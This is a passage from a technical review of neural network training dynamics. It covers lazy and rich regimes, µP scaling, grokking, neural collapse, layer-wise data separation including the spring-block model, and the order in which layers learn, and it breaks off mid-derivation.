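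Simon and colleagues reproduced one of their experiments with an output multiplier. They trained a "student" network with 200 hidden ReLU units to match a "teacher" network with three, using two-dimensional inputs. With a multiplier of 0.1, the student's hidden weight vectors grew a lot and turned until they clustered around the teacher's three directions. With a multiplier of 30, the student's weight vectors hardly moved, even though the loss fell.

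In the original experiment, Chizat and colleagues instead varied the scale of the initial weights. They repeated the experiment with 100-dimensional inputs and measured the error on new data. This error rose with the initialization scale until it plateaued at exactly the error of the linearized model. The lazy student could fit its training examples without learning the teacher's features, but it generalized worse than students with smaller initial weights.

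### Which settings make a network lazy?

Initialization scale and output scale are closely related. In a network with $L$ weight matrices and ReLU units or no nonlinearity, multiplying every weight by $\lambda$ multiplies the output by $\lambda^L$. Doubling the initial weights of a five-layer network is therefore like multiplying its output by 32, provided the initial output does not grow as well. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) tested this relationship in two-layer networks and found, as expected, that the relative movement of the weights depended on the output multiplier times the square of the initialization scale.

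Larger targets also make the weights change more. If the target in the two-weight example is 1,000 instead of 1, even weights that start at 10 have to more than triple. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) combines these effects in a weight-to-target ratio. Smaller initial weights, a smaller output multiplier, larger targets or smaller inputs all lower this ratio and so move a network toward the rich regime. Smaller inputs have this effect because the weights then have to grow more to produce the same output.

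Noise can also move a network out of the lazy regime during training. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026) analyzes SGD with random noise added to the labels. The noise gradually shrinks the first layer's weights, and with high probability every hidden unit eventually moves further than the paper's definition of laziness allows.

The training regime affects the geometry of the representation. In *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?* (Korte, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026), recurrent networks, which feed their hidden activity back into themselves, learned two tasks in sequence. Their hidden activity used many directions when the initial weights were large and few when they were small. Giving each task its own module made little difference in networks with large initial weights. In networks with small initial weights, the modules produced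 overlapping representations for similar tasks and more separate ones for dissimilar tasks.

### The balance between layers

The settings so far change the overall scale. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, studied what happens when one layer starts larger than another. Their simplest model is a linear network with one hidden unit, $f(x) = a\,w\cdot x$, where $w$ is the vector of incoming weights and $a$ is the outgoing weight. Gradient flow conserves

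$$\delta = \eta_w a^2 - \eta_a\|w\|^2,$$

where $\eta_w$ and $\eta_a$ are the learning rates of the two layers. This extends the conservation law from the previous section to layers with different learning rates.

A start with positive $\delta$ is called upstream because the earlier layer learns faster, as in network B from the first section. A start with negative $\delta$ is called downstream because the later layer learns faster. If $\delta$ is zero, the start is called balanced.

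In the linear model, training is rich from a balanced initialization. From a strongly downstream initialization, training is lazy first and rich later, because the outgoing weight quickly fits as much of the data as possible and then $w$ slowly turns toward the right direction. From a strongly upstream initialization, the large and nearly fixed $a^2$ dominates the NTK and keeps it almost constant, so Kunin and colleagues classify this case as lazy.

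This classification needs some care because a network's hidden representation can change substantially even when its NTK barely changes, though the two usually stay nearly fixed together. Network B's NTK grows by only 5% during training, but its hidden activity nearly quadruples.

When a ReLU unit's incoming weights turn, the set of inputs that activate it can change, which changes the NTK even if $a^2$ stays fixed. An upstream start with small overall scale makes the weights turn very fast, so the activation patterns change a lot while the weights move only a short distance. A downstream start leaves the activation patterns almost unchanged at first, so the network fits the data by adjusting how strongly it uses each unit. In Kunin and colleagues' version of the student–teacher task, small upstream starts gave the lowest test loss.

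They also changed the balance in more practical networks. Initial weights that made the first layer learn faster led image-recognition networks to develop filters that looked more like edge detectors, and let networks learn a synthetic hierarchical task from fewer examples. These experiments go beyond the theory, which covers only shallow nonlinear networks and leaves out the noise and finite steps of SGD.

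### Keeping features moving in wide networks

Making a network wider can freeze its hidden layers. The maximal update parametrization, or µP, prevents this by adjusting the initial weights and learning rates to the width. The table compares µP with the scaling that leads to the NTK limit. The entries come from Chizat and Netrapalli, except for the last row, which follows from the others. They apply to plain gradient descent at fixed depth and show only the dependence on the width $m$.

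| | NTK scaling | µP |
|---|---|---|
| Initial size of input-layer weights | 1 | 1 |
| Initial size of hidden-layer weights | $1/\sqrt m$ | $1/\sqrt m$ |
| Initial size of output-layer weights | $1/\sqrt m$ | $1/m$ |
| Learning rate, input layer | 1 | $m$ |
| Learning rate, hidden layers | $1/m$ | 1 |
| Learning rate, output layer | $1/m$ | $1/m$ |
| Change in a hidden unit's activity in one step | $1/\sqrt m$ | 1 |

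The earlier count shows why µP works. With one hidden layer, the output weights have size $1/m$, so the gradient for each unit's incoming weights is also about $1/m$. A learning rate of $m$ cancels this factor, so each unit's activity changes by about 1. The output sums these $m$ changes, each multiplied by a weight of size $1/m$, so it also changes by about 1. Each hidden unit has such a small effect on the output that the network can only reduce its loss if the units' activities change a lot.

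For a matrix between two hidden layers, the update is the outer product of an error signal and the incoming activity $h$. On the same input, this update changes the next layer by the learning rate times the error signal times $\|h\|^2$. In µP these three factors have sizes 1, $1/m$ and $m$, so the change is again about 1. Increasing the width from 100 to 10,000 would shrink the change tenfold under NTK scaling, but not under µP.

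µP is called "maximal" because every layer's update has the largest possible effect and the output layer also starts as large as possible. Anything larger would make activations or outputs blow up as the width grows. Yang and Hu, who introduced µP in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020), proved that it is the only stable rule with both properties within a broad family of scaling rules. Its drawback is that an infinitely wide µP network outputs exactly zero before training.

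### The feature speed formula and depth

The first section introduced Chizat and Netrapalli's feature speed formula. Its derivation is short. During a very small step, the part of the loss reduction that comes from the weights up to layer $v$ equals $-b_v\cdot\dot f_v$, where $b_v$ is the backward signal and $\dot f_v$ is the velocity of the layer's activations. By the definition of an angle, this is $\|b_v\|\,\|\dot f_v\|\cos\theta_v$, and rearranging gives the formula. For a layer with $m$ units, one can write it as

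$$\frac{\text{typical speed of a unit}}{\text{rate of loss reduction}} = \frac{1}{m\,\cos\theta_v\;\bar b_v},$$

where $\bar b_v$ is the typical size of an entry of $b_v$. Under NTK scaling $\bar b_v$ is about $1/\sqrt m$, so the units slow down as the network widens. Under µP it is about $1/m$, so they don't.

The angle $\theta_v$ depends on depth. At each layer, a matrix converts the backward signal into the movement of the activations. Chizat and Netrapalli showed that in very wide networks at initialization, the cosine of $\theta_v$ is the average of this matrix's eigenvalues divided by their root mean square. If all the eigenvalues are equal, the cosine is 1 and the activations move in exactly the direction that reduces the loss fastest. If one eigenvalue out of 100 dominates, the cosine is about 0.1. The activations then travel about ten times as far for the same reduction in loss,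 and most of that movement is perpendicular to the direction of fastest reduction.

In plain ReLU networks, the eigenvalues become more uneven with depth, and the cosine at layer $v$ falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt v$. With µP's output scale and learning rates set so that features move at a normal speed, the loss in such a network falls more slowly as the depth $L$ increases. Chizat and Netrapalli correct this by making the initial output weights $\sqrt L$ times larger.

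Residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input, can avoid the problem. If the corrections are scaled by $1/\sqrt L$, the cosine stays well above zero at any depth. Chizat and Netrapalli proved this for linear residual networks and found the same behavior in experiments with ReLU residual networks. These results cover only the first step from a random start, so they don't show how the angle changes later in training. The proofs also consider only one input at a time.

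### Grokking as a change of regime

A network can also start lazy and become rich later. Kumar and colleagues proposed that this explains grokking, in which a network generalizes long after fitting its training examples. On their account, the network first fits the examples using its initial features, which suit the task badly. Performance on new data improves only later, after the features have slowly adapted.

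In one study, a small network was trained on a target equal to the square of the input's component along one hidden direction. The units compute $\phi(h) = h + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}h^2$, so a small $\epsilon$ makes the initial NTK strongly favor linear functions. With $D$ input dimensions, a lazy network needs about $D^2/(2\epsilon)$ examples to generalize, while one that learns features can do so with a number roughly proportional to $D$. Between these two sample sizes, a network that fits the data lazily predicts poorly, but it can still improve by learning features. The loss on new data rose at first because the network was fitting a linear pattern that the target didn't contain.

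A larger output multiplier lengthened the delay, and a small enough one removed it. Changing $\epsilon$ to make the initial features worse also lengthened the delay, but it lowered the final error on new data because the network had to learn better features.

Grokking can happen without weight decay or shrinking weights, which earlier explanations had treated as its cause. Kumar and colleagues showed this with a two-layer network that grokked modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) using plain gradient descent and no weight decay, while its weights grew. They also eliminated the delay before generalization by changing only the output multiplier, both on handwritten digits and in a one-layer transformer, the architecture behind language models. Kunin and colleagues later shortened the delay substantially in a similar transformer by shrinking the initial values of its input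 layer, which held under 6% of its weights.

This is good evidence that laziness controls the delay, but weight decay probably still has a role. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a fast phase that reaches the lazy solution, followed by a slow drift toward the rich one, with weight decay triggering or speeding up the drift. Without it, the transition tends to come later and be less sharp. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still considers the causal role of weight size unclear. Kumar and colleagues can't predict exactly how many examples or training steps the transition takes, and they acknowledge that the contribution of adaptive optimizers such as Adam is poorly understood. (A later section covers the order in which layers change during grokking.)

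### Where do practical networks lie?

Practical networks are usually not fully lazy. Chizat and colleagues found that standard image-recognition networks became less accurate as they were pushed toward the lazy regime, until they did no better than some classical linear methods. Kunin and colleagues note that the NTK of networks with standard initializations changes a lot early in training. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) also conclude in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* that practical networks often operate far from the lazy limit. Fine-tuning may be an exception, since Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that language models stay close to their linearization when people train them further on a new task.

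The fully rich limit is an idealization too, because it requires infinite width or vanishingly small initial weights. Real networks have neither, so it makes more sense to treat richness as a matter of degree. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that for some tasks, networks between the two extremes generalize better than fully rich ones.

Kernel distance is one way to measure where a network falls between lazy and rich. It is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the NTK at the start of training and the NTK later in training. It is near 0 for lazy networks and can rise toward 1 for rich ones. But like CKA, it ignores overall scale, so it equals 0 for both two-weight networks at the start of this section, including the one whose weights grew tenfold.

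Even a perfect measure of richness would show how much the features moved but not which features formed. Kunin and colleagues observe that the features depend on the specific problem, and that researchers often define rich learning simply as learning that isn't lazy. In very deep residual networks, for example, the representation changes smoothly from layer to layer if each layer's correction is multiplied by $1/L$, but more like a random walk if the factor is $1/\sqrt L$. Simon and colleagues report that transformers scaled in these two ways converge to qualitatively different solutions, and that it isn't yet clear which limit matters more.

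## How is the work divided among the layers?

A network can be far from lazy and still do most of its useful processing in a few layers. Measures such as kernel distance describe the whole network, so they can't show whether the second layer or the ninth did more to separate the classes. That requires measuring how much each layer adds to the separation. The last hidden layer is a good place to start, because long training tends to give it a very simple representation.

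### Neural collapse in the last hidden layer

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three families of image classifiers on seven standard datasets, and continued long after the networks had classified almost every training image correctly. The loss can still fall in this phase because cross-entropy reaches zero only when the network assigns all probability to the correct label.

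The last hidden layer keeps changing too. Its activations for images of the same class converge to their class average. The vectors from the average over all images to each class average become equally long and point as far apart as possible. With $C$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two of these vectors approaches $-1/(C-1)$. Three class averages therefore form an equilateral triangle, four form a regular tetrahedron, and with ten classes every pair of vectors is about 96 degrees apart. The output weights for each class also line up with that class's vector, so the network ends up choosing the class whose average is nearest.

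Papyan and colleagues named this neural collapse. A fully collapsed layer retains nothing about a training image except its class. With ten classes, it uses nine directions equally, so its effective rank is 9. For this kind of task, we can predict the geometry of the last hidden layer knowing very little about the network, but the prediction applies only to that layer and only after very long training.

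### Measuring progress layer by layer

Neural collapse suggests a way to score the other layers, which is to ask how far each one has got toward grouping the inputs by class. The data separation ratio, which came up earlier for linear networks, measures this. At layer $\ell$, it is

$$R_\ell = \frac{\operatorname{Tr}\,\Sigma^{\text{within}}_\ell}{\operatorname{Tr}\,\Sigma^{\text{between}}_\ell}.$$

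Here $\Sigma^{\text{within}}_\ell$ is the covariance of the activations around their own class averages, $\Sigma^{\text{between}}_\ell$ is the covariance of the class averages, and the trace, $\operatorname{Tr}$, sums the variances of all units. A fully collapsed layer has a ratio of zero.

The load curve plots $D_\ell = \ln R_\ell$ against the layer number. Layer $\ell$'s contribution is the drop from the previous layer, $d_\ell = D_{\ell-1} - D_\ell$. Because of the logarithm, a layer that cuts the ratio from 8 to 4 contributes as much as one that cuts it from 0.2 to 0.1.

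Some papers use a different ratio, $\operatorname{Tr}\big(\Sigma^{\text{within}}_\ell(\Sigma^{\text{between}}_\ell)^{+}\big)$, where the plus sign denotes the pseudoinverse. This version counts variation within classes only along the directions that distinguish the classes. If two classes differ along one direction and the examples within each class vary along a second, a layer that shrinks the second direction lowers the simple ratio but leaves this one unchanged. The choice of ratio matters a lot in linear networks but little in most nonlinear ones.

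### The law of data separation

*A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning* (He and Su, 2022) found that in many well-trained classifiers, every layer multiplies the alternative ratio by about the same factor, so the load curve is a straight line. In a 20-layer network trained with Adam on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the factor was 0.818, which halves the ratio every three and a half layers and leaves about 2% of it by the last hidden layer.

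The logarithm of the ratio fell almost linearly with layer number. In networks with 4, 8 and 20 layers and with three optimizers, the correlation between the two was between −0.997 and −1.000. This pattern appeared before neural collapse. In the 20-layer network, the correlation reached −0.996 after 100 passes through the data, while the last layer's ratio didn't settle until after 400 passes.

He and Su also showed that two networks can fit the same data equally well but divide the work differently. They trained one 20-layer network normally, and in another they trained the first ten layers while holding the rest fixed, then did the reverse. Both classified every training image correctly, but the normally trained network had a straighter load curve and was more accurate on new images (23.9% against 19.7%). Both accuracies are low because the networks were trained on only 1,000 tiny images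 from CIFAR-10.

According to He and Su, equal division might help because it makes the result least sensitive to disturbances. Suppose two layers together cut the ratio to 1% of its starting value. If each layer multiplies it by 0.1 and a disturbance raises both factors by 0.01, the result is 0.11 × 0.11, or 1.21%. If the factors are 0.5 and 0.02, the same disturbance gives 0.51 × 0.03, or 1.53%. The argument assumes that the disturbance is the same size in every layer, which they consider improbable in practice.

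There is a lot of evidence that the regularity is brittle, much of it from the same paper:

- For each optimizer, He and Su tried five or seven learning rates and chose the one that gave the straightest line. They did see the pattern at other learning rates, but this selection makes the near-perfect correlations less impressive.
- The law was often unclear without batch normalization, a step that rescales each unit's activity to a standard mean and variance within every batch.
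- In residual networks, the line was straight only when they counted a block of two or three layers as one unit, and it was less clear in the deeper ResNet18.
- They found no such law in BERT, a language model that they fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of sentences.

The law also has not been derived for the networks where it appears. Wang and colleagues' compression theorem and *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) prove that the simple ratio falls at least geometrically in certain linear networks. But He and Su's ratio hardly changes under linear transformations, so their result depends on nonlinearities, which the theorems leave out.

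### Nonlinearity against noise

Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2025), in *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, varied two factors at once to find out what determines when the layers divide the work equally. Their standard network had seven hidden layers of 100 units with batch normalization, and they trained it with Adam on 2,560 handwritten digits from MNIST.

They controlled the nonlinearity with a leaky ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and multiplies negative ones by a constant $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$ the units are linear, and at $\alpha = 0$ they are ordinary ReLUs. In separate experiments, they increased the noise by raising the learning rate, raising the dropout rate, making the batches smaller, or randomizing some labels and adding noise to the images.

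All four experiments gave the same phase diagram. With strong nonlinearity and little noise, the load curve was concave, falling slowly at first and steeply at the end, so the later layers did most of the separating. Adding noise straightened the curve. With still more noise, it became convex, and the early layers did most of the separating. Stronger nonlinearity had the opposite effect, so a more nonlinear network needed more noise to straighten the curve.

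It is not surprising that the settings can stand in for one another. Shi and colleagues approximate SGD by a smooth path with random kicks whose size is proportional to $\sqrt{\eta/B}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $B$ is the batch size. Halving the batch size therefore adds as much noise as doubling the learning rate. For small dropout rates $q$, a similar approximation gives kicks proportional to $\sqrt{\eta q}$. (How this noise selects among weights that fit equally well is a matter for a later section.)

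The straightest curves also tended to come with the best accuracy on new data. In one comparison of three learning rates on MNIST, the results were:

| Learning rate | Load curve | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | Concave | 91.93% |
| 0.001 | Straight | 92.52% |
| 0.01 | Convex | 89.99% |

The concave and straight cases differ by only 0.6 percentage points, and each was run only once. But the same relationship held in the phase diagrams, which average ten runs per setting, and in networks of other depths and widths. It also held in some regression tasks, where Shi and colleagues replaced the separation ratio with the error of the best linear prediction from each layer.

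They then tried using the curve to guide training. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image, had converged on MNIST with a concave curve. Resuming training with 5% dropout straightened the curve and improved test accuracy, while 30% dropout later made the curve convex and lowered accuracy. Dropout affects generalization in other ways, so this result doesn't show that the straight curve caused the improvement.

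### A chain of springs

Shi and colleagues explain the phase diagram by comparing a network to a row of blocks on a rough table. A spring connects the first block to a wall, more springs connect each block to the next, and something pulls the free end of the last spring to a distance $y$ from the wall. Each block represents a hidden layer. The stretch of spring $\ell$ represents the contribution $d_\ell$, and the last spring represents the output layer. The pull represents the training loss, friction represents nonlinearity, and random shaking represents noise.

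Start without shaking. If every spring has stiffness $k$, block $\ell$ feels a pull of $k\,d_{\ell+1}$ from the right and $k\,d_\ell$ from the left. It slides to the right until the difference is no larger than the friction $\mu$, so it stops when

$$d_{\ell+1} - d_\ell = \frac{\mu}{k}.$$

Each spring is therefore longer than the one before it by the same amount. With $L$ blocks there are $L+1$ springs, and their stretches must add up to $y$:

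$$y = (L+1)\,d_1 + \frac{\mu}{k}\,\frac{L(L+1)}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d_1 = \frac{y}{L+1} - \frac{\mu L}{2k}.$$

With three hidden layers, a total extension of 1 and $\mu/k = 0.05$, the first spring stretches by $0.25 - 0.075 = 0.175$, and the others by 0.225, 0.275 and 0.325. Friction absorbs some of the pull at each block, so less of it reaches the springs near the wall. In a network, the output layer's gradient passes back through no nonlinearity, while the gradients of earlier layers pass through several.

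The derivation assumes that the pull is strong enough to move every block. In this example, the first spring wouldn't stretch if $\mu/k$ were above about 0.17. An unstretched first spring corresponds to a network in which only the later layers learn.

Shaking changes the result because it sometimes pushes blocks to the left, and friction then acts to the right. Suppose the friction is $\mu_\rightarrow$ for rightward movement and $\mu_\leftarrow$ for leftward movement. When the kicks are much larger than the friction, a block spends about half of its time moving each way, and the average friction is

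$$\mu_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\mu_\rightarrow - \mu_\leftarrow}{2}.$$

This replaces $\mu$ in the earlier formula. If the two frictions are equal, they cancel and the springs stretch equally. If leftward friction is greater, $\mu_{\text{eff}}$ is negative and the order reverses. The table shows this for the same three-block chain.

| | Spring 1 | Spring 2 | Spring 3 | Spring 4 (output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
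| No friction | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| $\mu_\rightarrow/k = 0.05$, no shaking | 0.175 | 0.225 | 0.275 | 0.325 |
| $\mu_\rightarrow/k = 0.05$, $\mu_\leftarrow/k = 0.15$, strong shaking | 0.325 | 0.275 | 0.225 | 0.175 |

As the shaking increases, the chain moves gradually from the second row to the third, passing through a nearly even division. The networks show the same sequence of concave, straight and convex curves.

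The second row also shows why a correlation near −1 is weak evidence that the layers divide the work equally. The last spring there stretches nearly twice as far as the first, yet the correlation between position in the chain and remaining distance is still −0.993. He and Su's correlations are only slightly closer to −1.

### How far does the analogy go?

The spring model gives a single explanation for the effects of several training settings and correctly predicts the direction in which each one bends the load curve. However, it doesn't derive friction from a network's equations. Shi and colleagues chose the friction and noise values so that the model's curves would resemble the measured ones, so the model can't predict the curve for a specific learning rate and batch size, such as 0.001 and 100.

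The convex curves require leftward friction to be greater than rightward friction. The justification is that noise such as dropout accumulates as activity passes up through the network, so the deepest layers receive the noisiest gradients. This is plausible, but it is an argument by analogy. Friction also doesn't correspond exactly to nonlinear units. A linear network trained on random orthogonal data still produced a convex curve with large steps or 10% dropout, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the nonlinear training dynamics that even linear networks have.

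The connection to test accuracy is even looser. Among chains with the same total extension, the one with equal stretches stores the least elastic energy. In the example, it stores about 5% less than the chain with friction. Shi and colleagues inferred from this that equal division might be more stable and so generalize better. But a chain of springs has no test data, so the evidence for the connection comes entirely from the networks.

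Some experiments also don't fit the model. With larger training sets, the load curves were more likely to be wavy, neither concave nor convex, although dropout helped flatten them. On CIFAR-10, when the learning rate was the source of noise, the best accuracy came with slightly concave curves instead of straight ones. Shi and colleagues suspect that the learning rate isn't simply another kind of noise. The model also assumes that the hidden layers are alike, which isn't true of many practical architectures.

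Very deep networks can have layers that contribute nothing. In a 20-layer network, separation stopped improving and got worse between the 14th and 18th layers. Shi and colleagues removed everything after layer 13 and trained a new output layer, which gave a test accuracy of 89.6%. Retraining the whole shortened network raised the accuracy to 90.1%.

### Later layers that add little accuracy

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, had already found a sharper division of this kind in larger image classifiers. They trained a linear probe on each layer and recorded the first layer whose probe reached 95% of the whole network's accuracy. CINIC-10, which appears in the table, has ten classes like CIFAR-10 but several times as many images, while CIFAR-100 has 100 classes.

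| Network | Number of layers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 13 | Layer 4 | – | – |
| VGG (plain convolutional) | 19 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 | Layer 7 |
| ResNet (residual) | 34 | Layer 20 | Layer 29 | Layer 17 |

They call the layers up to this point the extractor and the rest the tunnel. The tunnel adds very little accuracy, but it compresses the representation. In the fully connected and VGG networks, the compressed representation uses about as many directions as there are classes.

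This does not contradict equal division, because the two findings measure different things. Once a linear probe can separate the classes, its accuracy has little room to improve, but the variation within each class can keep shrinking at every layer. A network could therefore have both a perfectly straight load curve and a long tunnel. Wang and colleagues saw this combination in the CIFAR-10 networks described earlier.

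The length of the tunnel depends on the task and the architecture. Adding layers to a fully connected network lengthened the tunnel but not the extractor. Training on more classes shortened the tunnel, while the much larger number of images in CINIC-10 made no difference for VGG. The tunnel also forms early in training. In a VGG network, the number of directions used by the deeper layers collapsed within the first 75 steps.

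The tunnel layers' weights change little after that, but the changes are necessary. When Masarczyk and colleagues reset those weights to their initial values, accuracy fell sharply. They also trained a network on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, saving the extractor and the tunnel after each stage. On the first task, the first extractor reached 92.0% accuracy with its own tunnel and 92.5% with the second tunnel, while the second extractor reached only 50.7% with the first tunnel. So the tunnel's compression was largely interchangeable between these two tasks, but the extractor was specific to each one.

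Compression can make a representation less useful for other tasks. Masarczyk and colleagues trained probes on the layers of CIFAR-10 networks to recognize ten classes from CIFAR-100. The probes were usually most accurate at the last layer before the tunnel, and accuracy declined through the tunnel as the number of directions fell. These networks are all image classifiers, so the result may not hold for networks trained in other ways.

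However, networks that compress more can also be more accurate. In *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Yadav (2026) compared 52 image classifiers that others had trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Yadav measured each network's effective dimension using squared variances, similar to the effective ranks in the first section. Networks that reduced this dimension more between their first and last layers tended to be more accurate (a correlation of −0.65 between accuracy and the log-ratio of last to first). But networks with a higher dimension in the last layer also tended to be more accurate (0.50, or 0.67 after controlling for the number of weights). Both results could hold if the more accurate networks start with many more directions and still have more in the last layer. Because these networks differ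 in many ways besides their geometry, the correlations can't show what the compression itself does.

### The layer most aligned with the labels

One can also ask which layer's weights are best placed to move the output toward the correct labels. This depends on the layer's own part of the neural tangent kernel, which counts only changes to that layer's weights. For a network with one output, the outer-product form of the gradient splits this part into two factors:

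$$K_\ell(x,x') = \big(h_{\ell-1}(x)\cdot h_{\ell-1}(x')\big)\,\big(g_\ell(x)\cdot g_\ell(x')\big),$$

where $g_\ell$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the layer's summed inputs. The first factor measures how similar the two inputs' activations are just below the layer, and the second measures how similar their backward signals are.

In *Feature Learning and Signal Propagation in Deep Neural Networks*, Lou, Mingard and colleagues (2022) used CKA to measure how closely each layer's kernel aligns with a table of which inputs share a label. Earlier work had found that this alignment rises during training and usually peaks in a hidden layer, while remaining low at both ends of the network. Lou and colleagues proposed the Equilibrium Hypothesis to explain this pattern.

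Their starting point is a very wide ReLU network before training. Random layers gradually erase the differences between inputs, so the forward factor becomes less informative toward the output and the backward factor becomes less informative toward the input. At layer $\ell$ of a network with $L$ layers, the informative part of the forward factor is proportional to $1/\ell^2$. For layers that are early relative to the depth, the backward factor is proportional to $(\ell/L)^3$. The hypothesis is that alignment peaks where the two are of similar size:

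$$\frac{1}{\ell^2} \approx \Big(\frac{\ell}{L}\Big)^3, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \ell \approx L^{3/5}$$

up to a constant factor. If that factor is 1, the peak is near layer 4 in a 10-layer network and near layer 16 in a 100-layer one. In trained, fully connected networks on three image datasets, the peak moved with depth roughly as this formula predicts once Lou and colleagues had fitted the constant.

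Here, unusually, a calculation about the untrained network predicts something about the layers after training. But the link between the two is a conjecture, and the constant depends on the training settings. Larger learning rates moved the peak to earlier layers in fully connected networks on Fashion-MNIST, an effect for which Lou and colleagues have no theory. In Shi and colleagues' phase diagram, more noise also shifts the work to earlier layers. The peak's position depends on the architecture too. It was in the middle layers of a VGG network but very near the end of ResNet18.

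### Which layers does the loss function change?

Error signals from the loss reach every layer, so a different loss could change the whole network. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, tested this by training a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet with nine losses, including ordinary cross-entropy, squared error, and versions of cross-entropy with extra penalties or with dropout before the output layer.

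The early and middle layers were very similar, as measured by CKA, whichever loss the networks were trained with. Consistent differences appeared only in the last third of the network, where the alternatives to ordinary cross-entropy all separated the ImageNet classes more strongly. The table gives three examples. The class separation score compares distances within classes to distances overall, and equals 1 when the representations in each class all point in the same direction. The last column is the accuracy of a linear classifier that identifies car models from the final hidden layer.

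| Loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Accuracy on car models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.349 | 60.3% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 36.7% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 15.3% |

Cosine softmax is a form of cross-entropy that uses only the angles between activations and output weights. Kornblith and colleagues varied its temperature to change class separation without switching to another loss. Raising the temperature from 0.01 to 0.08 raised the separation score from 0.236 to 0.770 and lowered accuracy at classifying car models from 62.9% to 25.7%. ImageNet accuracy rose from 74.9% to 77.6%, but almost all of that gain had come by a temperature of 0.03, and further separation only hurt transfer to other tasks.

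The main exception was a dataset of cat and dog breeds, where moderately stronger separation helped slightly. Twenty-five of its 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes, so discarding all information except the ImageNet class does less damage there.

These differences nearly disappeared when Kornblith and colleagues trained the entire network further on each new task. Average accuracy then ranged only from 85.1% to 86.4% across the nine losses. The late layers, the ones the loss had changed, are also the ones that change substantially during this further training.

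## In what order do layers form, and how do they affect one another?

Load curves and probes show how a trained network divides its work among its layers, but not which layers formed first. To study this, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, compared the layers at many points in training with those of the finished network. To measure how similar two layers were, they first kept only the directions that account for 99% of each layer's variance, because they found that many of the weaker directions were mostly noise. They then found the linear transformations that make the two layers match as closely as possible, and averaged the correlations between the matched directions.

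In a convolutional network and a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, layers reached their final representations in order from input to output, except for the very top layers. Raghu and colleagues then froze layers in this order, so that the fifth layer of ten stopped learning halfway through training. This saved computation and seemed to improve accuracy on new images.

This order is partly to be expected, because a layer's activity depends on every layer beneath it and can hardly settle while they are still changing. The score is also largely insensitive to linear transformations, so a layer that counts as settled may still be reducing the variation within each class.

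Later papers found the same tendency but disagreed on its cause. *Which Layer is Learning Faster?* attributes it to flatter minima for the earlier layers, which make their gradients more stable. *Rethinking Neural Network Learning Rates* (2026) notes that the tendency contradicts a common intuition that early layers should learn slowest, since error signals often shrink on their way back through a network. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) raises the possibility that early layers stop changing only because little error signal still reaches them. Raghu and colleagues' score can't distinguish a layer that has stopped changing for this reason from one that has finished learning.

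Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, instead found changes that were strongest near the output. Billa trained small transformers on eight tasks at once, including sorting and multiplication. Within the first 200 to 1,000 steps, the effective rank of their representations fell sharply. It then recovered, and accuracy on the harder tasks rose only after that. In all 32 combinations of task and network tested, the fall was largest in the layers nearest the output and smallest in the earliest ones.

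Billa considers this inconsistent with features building from the bottom up. But a fall in rank shows how strongly a layer changes early in training, while Raghu and colleagues measured how close each layer was to its final form. A late layer could easily change first and still take the longest to reach that form.

### What the hidden layers wait for

An earlier section described grokking as a change from lazy to rich training. Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, follows the error signal to show why the hidden layer may need the output layer to learn first.

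Take a network with one hidden layer and squared loss. Let $F$ contain the hidden activations, with one row per training example, and let $V$ contain the output weights and $Y$ the targets. Leaving out the subtraction of averages, the hidden layer receives the error signal

$$G = (Y - FV)\,V^\top.$$

If the output weights start out tiny and random, this signal is tiny and random too. But the output weights immediately begin to grow at the rate $F^\top Y$, so after a short time $t$ they are about $t\,F^\top Y$. The outputs are still close to zero at that point, which gives

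$$G \approx t\,YY^\top F.$$

The matrix $YY^\top$ shows which examples share an answer, so the signal now pushes each hidden unit to respond similarly to those examples. This information reaches the hidden layer only because the output layer has started to connect random features with answers.

Tian divides training into three stages. In the first, the output layer fits the examples using the random features. A perfect fit would make the error $Y-FV$ zero and end the signal to the hidden layer, but weight decay prevents this by keeping the output weights slightly too small. Under Tian's assumptions, the remaining error produces a signal proportional to the weight decay times $YY^\top F$. In an experiment on addition modulo 71, with a network trained on 40% of the possible sums, the output weights made their large changes before the hidden weights did. The network grokked with a weight decay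 of 0.0002 but not with zero.

Kumar and colleagues produced grokking without weight decay. Tian suggests that plain gradient descent may fit the output weights more slowly than Adam does, which would give the early signal more time to change the hidden layer.

In the second stage, the hidden units learn independently, because the signal to each one depends only on its own activity. A unit with incoming weights $w$ climbs the function

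$$E(w) = \tfrac12\,\|Y^\top\sigma(Xw)\|^2,$$

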